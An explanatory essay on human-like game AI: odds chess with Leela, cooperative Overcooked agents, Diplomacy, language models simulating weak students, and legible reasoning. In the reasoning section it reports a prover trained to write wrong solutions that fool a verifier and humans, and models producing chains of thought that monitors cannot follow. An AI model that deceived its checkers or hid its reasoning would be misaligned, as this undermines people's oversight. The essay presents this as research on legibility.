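Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Navara faced the normal network and Liang the retrained one. Two short matches against different people can't measure the improvement precisely, but the change from 30% to 68% is large. Xiong's victory was also an exception, because several other grandmasters had tried for the prize he won and none came close to an even score at that speed.

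*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela plays when it is behind. It avoids exchanges, even if that means retreating a piece to a worse square, and chooses unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. In Jerusalem, where the rook-odds players had an average rating of 2166, its wins came from complications that masters could usually have solved with enough time. No player there won a game with less than 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure.

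These methods work best when people are short of time. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, had an hour per game plus increments and won the match. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, estimates that at such slow speeds a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds. In blitz at rook odds, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

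An engine that plays for its opponent's mistakes can also be exploited. Benjamin won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of chess programs. Leela also plays as if its opponents were good enough to score 50% despite the odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when an opening goes badly. In Jerusalem, the weaker players tended to accept these draws, while the stronger ones played on.

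## How far the chess results carry to other AI systems

An engine usually beats a human opponent even when it misjudges them, but if it misjudges a human partner, both can lose the game. Outside chess, people mostly want AI systems to help them, so misjudging a partner matters more. The chess research suggests that strength and usefulness to people need separate tests, that weakening a system does not make it easier to understand, and that predicting people is a separate skill. Researchers have since examined similar ideas in other games and with language models, though usually with less data and cruder measures than chess offers.

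### Why self-play suits opponents better than partners

AlphaZero trained by self-play, against copies of itself. Suppose such training ends with a strategy *x*\* for the program and *y*\* for the other player, each the best reply to the other, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the program's score. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so *y*\* is the reply that keeps the program's score lowest:

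$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y$$

A human opponent who plays anything else can only help the program. In a cooperative game the two players share the score, so *y*\* is the reply that makes it highest:

$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y$$

In a cooperative game, a person who does something unexpected can only do harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives small examples of a competitive game and a cooperative one. In the competitive game, the program's predicted score is 3 points, but it gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, the predicted score is 8 points, but the person's error reduces it to 1, the worst result possible.

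Cooperative games often have several equally good solutions. Two people who meet in a corridor can both step left or both step right. Suppose several programs each train with a copy of themselves and settle on a side at random. Each program always gets past its own copy, but two programs that trained separately get past each other only half the time. A two-player zero-sum game can also have several solutions, but they all guarantee the same score. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, add that competing copies keep getting new experience, because each gains by finding the other's weaknesses. But once two cooperating copies have found a solution that works, neither gains by trying another alone.

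### Cooperation in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward. Some programs trained only with copies of themselves or with other programs. Another trained with a small network that had learned to imitate people from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

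The programs trained without a model of people did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated person. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In another they moved as if everyone would walk round the room in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one kind of program. The program that had trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around an inflexible partner. The self-play programs also predicted people's actions poorly, as Stockfish and Leela do in chess.

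This is good evidence from outside chess that a high score in training does not measure how well a program works with people, but weaker evidence that the remedy has to come from human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 programs by self-play and saved each one at the start, in the middle and at the end of its training. They then trained a new program to cooperate with all 96 versions. The table shows the average number of soups per game that this program, and one trained only with the finished versions, delivered with three kinds of partner.

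| Partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play programs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained programs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, the new program scored higher than one that had trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. The comparison was weak, however, because the human model had little data. It learned from half of a set that held five recorded games per kitchen, whereas each original Maia network learned from millions of games.

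The half-trained partners resemble the early versions of Leela that predicted club players badly. They could be useful here without imitating people well, because the new program learned from them to cope with partners of varying skill. The choice of training partner may matter more in chess, where Hamade and colleagues found that a program built to partner Maia did badly with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength.

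Carroll and colleagues suspected that training one program in many different kitchens might recover much of the lost performance. Jha and colleagues tried this with a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens. Their program trained only with itself, but habits suited to one kitchen were little use in the next, so it had to learn more general ways of cooperating. When it played with people, it scored higher than programs that had trained with many partners in a single kitchen, and participants rated it above every other program in the study.

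In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. They also made the program predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. The program then played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It outscored five rival programs, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

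The program's internal numbers contained an estimate of its partner's skill, which loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience people reported. In one situation, the program put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was good. If its partner was poor, it carried the onion to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would cook. Predicting a partner therefore matters in Overcooked as it does in chess, but a program can learn to do it without recordings of people.

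Overcooked is a much smaller problem than chess, with six possible actions, so invented partners may cover most of what people do. But average scores can hide odd failures. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, the programs from the 2019 study, including the one trained with a human model, sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

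### Diplomacy and Go

Diplomacy has seven players, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't hold. One player's mistake may help a rival of the program instead of the program. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained programs by self-play without human games. The method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant, but in the full game the resulting strategy was incompatible with programs whose training had started from human games.

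*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that combines self-play and planning with a penalty for departing from human play, as KL-regularised search does in chess. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the program had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Staying close to human habits can therefore make a program stronger when its results depend on how several people respond. The tournament did not test whether people found the program easy to understand.

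*Matilda* notes that the superhuman Go engine KataGo has a companion network that imitates players of a chosen strength and historical period, and that KataGo can combine this network with its search to play in a human style. The chess approach of using a separate network for human moves therefore also works in Go. This extends the chess results only slightly, because Go also has fixed rules, ratings and large archives of games.

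### Language models that imitate weaker students

Teachers in training can practise on simulated pupils, and developers can test tutoring programs on them. A language model can play the pupil, but it faces the same difficulty as a weakened chess engine. It has to make the mistakes a particular kind of person makes, not just perform worse.

*SWIM* (2026) compared generated essays with those of real students. The median essay from models that only followed a prompt was 304 words long, compared with 167 for the students. When asked to imitate weak writers, Claude nearly matched their overall rate of grammatical errors, but mainly by putting too many spelling and capitalisation mistakes into overly simple sentences. Models trained for the task produced more realistic sentence structure but made too few errors.

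Language models can also get worse at imitating students on the problems where students need the most help. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many edits separated each generated mistake from the nearest real one. The distance grew on problems that students found harder.

Matching a test score is easier than matching mistakes, but models don't do that reliably either. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* gave 11 language models 489 questions from a national test for American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. It placed models and pupils on a common scale using item response theory, which in its simplest form gives the chance of a correct answer as

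$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. Without special instructions, strong models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling a model which grade to imitate changed its score, but no combination of model and prompt matched pupils across all the subjects and grades. As with Elo ratings, a model could match the pupils' ability on this scale and still get different questions wrong.

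*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the competence paradox. Prompting a model to act like a novice doesn't remove its ability to solve a problem. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues argue that a valid simulated pupil should apply the same misconception wherever it is relevant, make errors that follow from what the pupil is supposed to know, and otherwise perform at the pupil's level. Their argument is theoretical. However, Jiao and colleagues, who found knowledge behind Maia-2's beginner moves, cite Guo, Shi and Li (2026) among the evidence that language models playing novices may retain expert reasoning.

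Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, each containing at least one reply that didn't match the knowledge assigned to the pupil. The most common fault was knowing too much. In a lesson on subtraction, 67% of the faulty replies used knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had. The researchers chose only conversations that contained faults, so these figures don't show how often faults occur.

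They then took teachers' remarks that had led a model called GPT-5.3-chat to reveal too much, and gave the model the same remarks again with different amounts of context. The table shows how often its new replies violated the pupil's profile.

| What the model received | Subtraction lesson | Science lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's remark alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation included in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
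| Earlier conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Earlier conversation regenerated with its own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Testing the simulated pupil with single questions would have made it look more convincing than it was in a lesson. Chess researchers found the same problem with Allie, which predicted recorded moves well but lost pieces in strange ways when it played whole games.

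More capable models generally made fewer of these errors, so ability and faithful imitation don't always conflict. Language models learn largely from human writing, so a better one may also have learned more about how beginners think, whereas Leela gets stronger without training on any human games. But mathematical ability alone is not enough. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) found that DeepSeek was strong at mathematics but poor at following instructions to get only certain skills wrong, while Claude followed them better.

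Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. In conversations, GPT-5.5 departed from the pupil's profile slightly more often when the researchers set it to reason at length. Tree search similarly led Maia away from the mistakes people make, but Xu and colleagues did not establish why longer reasoning had this effect on GPT-5.5.

Developers are now trying remedies similar to those used in chess. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on each learner's records and tests it on answers it has not seen, much as researchers fine-tuned Maia on individual players. *PS²* (2026) trains a model to make typical conceptual and procedural errors, then blends it with a strong model to set the skill level.

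These studies support the chess finding that lowering a system's score does not make it behave like a real beginner. The broader claim that weakening a system doesn't make it understandable is plausible but less well tested, because the studies compared the models' errors with people's and did not measure whether people found weaker models easier to follow.

### Reasoning that people can check

A strong chess move may have no short explanation. Hamade and colleagues therefore propose a practical test, in which a move counts as interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. Language models can write out their reasoning, so one can instead test whether a reader can check it.

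In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model, the prover, to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. In a separate role, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier.

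People became better at judging the prover's honest solutions as this training went on, even though the training used only the small verifier's judgments. A weak model can therefore stand in for people during training, as Maia did in team chess. But people also became worse at catching the deceptive solutions, so training a model to write solutions that readers can follow can also teach it which errors they will miss.

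Not all later models became readable as they improved. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models that reason in writing before they answer. Many wrote passages that neither people nor monitoring programs could follow, then gave a clear answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. The Claude models were an exception and reasoned legibly, which suggests that legibility depends on how developers train a model and not on its ability alone.

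The case for measuring capability and usability separately also applies to written reasoning. Users need more than readability, because a clear explanation may leave out what determined the answer.

### Chess is unusually easy to measure

The chess results may not carry over to other fields because chess has a fixed goal, an engine that can score every move, and billions of recorded decisions by players of known strength. Teaching and medicine have nothing quite like this. Xu and colleagues had to use four language models to judge whether a reply suited the simulated pupil. When people reviewed about 200 replies on which at least three of these judges agreed, they confirmed the verdict 81% of the time. Models of human chess moves often differ by only a point or two, which would be hard to detect with judges like these.

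Chess is also always played on the same board, with a short list of legal moves. In the cooking game Overcooked, just moving the pots made most programs trained in a single kitchen fail. Homes and hospitals vary far more than the game's kitchens do.

The objection applies most strongly to the method that produced Maia, because predicting what people at each level will do requires records of many decisions by people of measured skill, and few other fields have them. Jiao and colleagues make the related point that telling a language model to act at a certain level does not show that it does so.

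The objection is weaker against the negative results. Vague goals and poor scoring can't explain why strong engines predict human moves badly, since chess has neither. The self-play programs in Overcooked also had an exact score to maximise, and they still cooperated badly with people. Where goals are vaguer, developers have even less reason to assume, without testing, that a capable system will suit its users.

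### Copying errors and giving superhuman help

A human-like system that only imitates people lacks the better-than-human skill that makes a superhuman system valuable. A chess program that plays exactly like a 1500-rated player can't show that player better moves, and a medical system that imitated doctors perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

But a system can use one model to predict a person and another method to choose its own actions. Carroll and colleagues' program learned to score as high as possible when paired with an imitation of a person, and it didn't have to behave like a person itself. It did better than the imitation in simulation, and in some kitchens a person paired with the program scored significantly higher than two people playing together. The skill-compatible programs in team chess used models of human moves in a similar way.

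Planning around a model of a person works only if the model's predictions are good enough. In Overcooked, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when it used a model trained on different recordings. An inaccurate model of a person can be worse than none if the program relies on it completely.

Pulling a system's own choices towards human habits also makes it less likely to try ideas that people would hardly consider, such as those grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games. An engine that ignores human habits is therefore still better for analysis and discovery, while a partner or tutor has to take account of what the other person will do next.

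### Acting like a person and serving one

Accurately predicting what people do is different from knowing what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with onions and tomatoes. Onion soup is quicker to make, so a program whose training partners all maximised the score learns to make only onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, the program adds onions and ruins it.

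Predicting people's actions more accurately is not always enough to help them, because the same action can express a preference or a mistake. Someone who keeps fetching tomatoes may want tomato soup, or may not know that onion soup is faster. A helpful partner would fetch more tomatoes in the first case and mention the onion soup in the second, but a model that only predicts the next action could be equally accurate in both.

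The problem is usually easy to miss in chess, because researchers can assume that a player wants to win, but it becomes clear when the player wants to learn. In the chess-club trial, players who could ask for the best move improved less, so a program that perfectly predicted and met their requests would have served them badly.

A system can also use knowledge of people's mistakes against them, as engines do in odds chess. Whether a model of human behaviour benefits anyone depends on the goal of the system that uses it.

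One reply is to train with partners who have varied preferences, including ones that lower the official score, so that the program learns to respond to what its partner seems to want. Prediction is still a means of helping here, but this doesn't show that a more human-like system is more helpful. Developers need to measure help separately, for example by checking whether people reached their own goals and, for a tutor, how well they perform later without it. Strouse and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did part of this by asking participants about their partners as well as counting soups, but people may like a partner that teaches them nothing.
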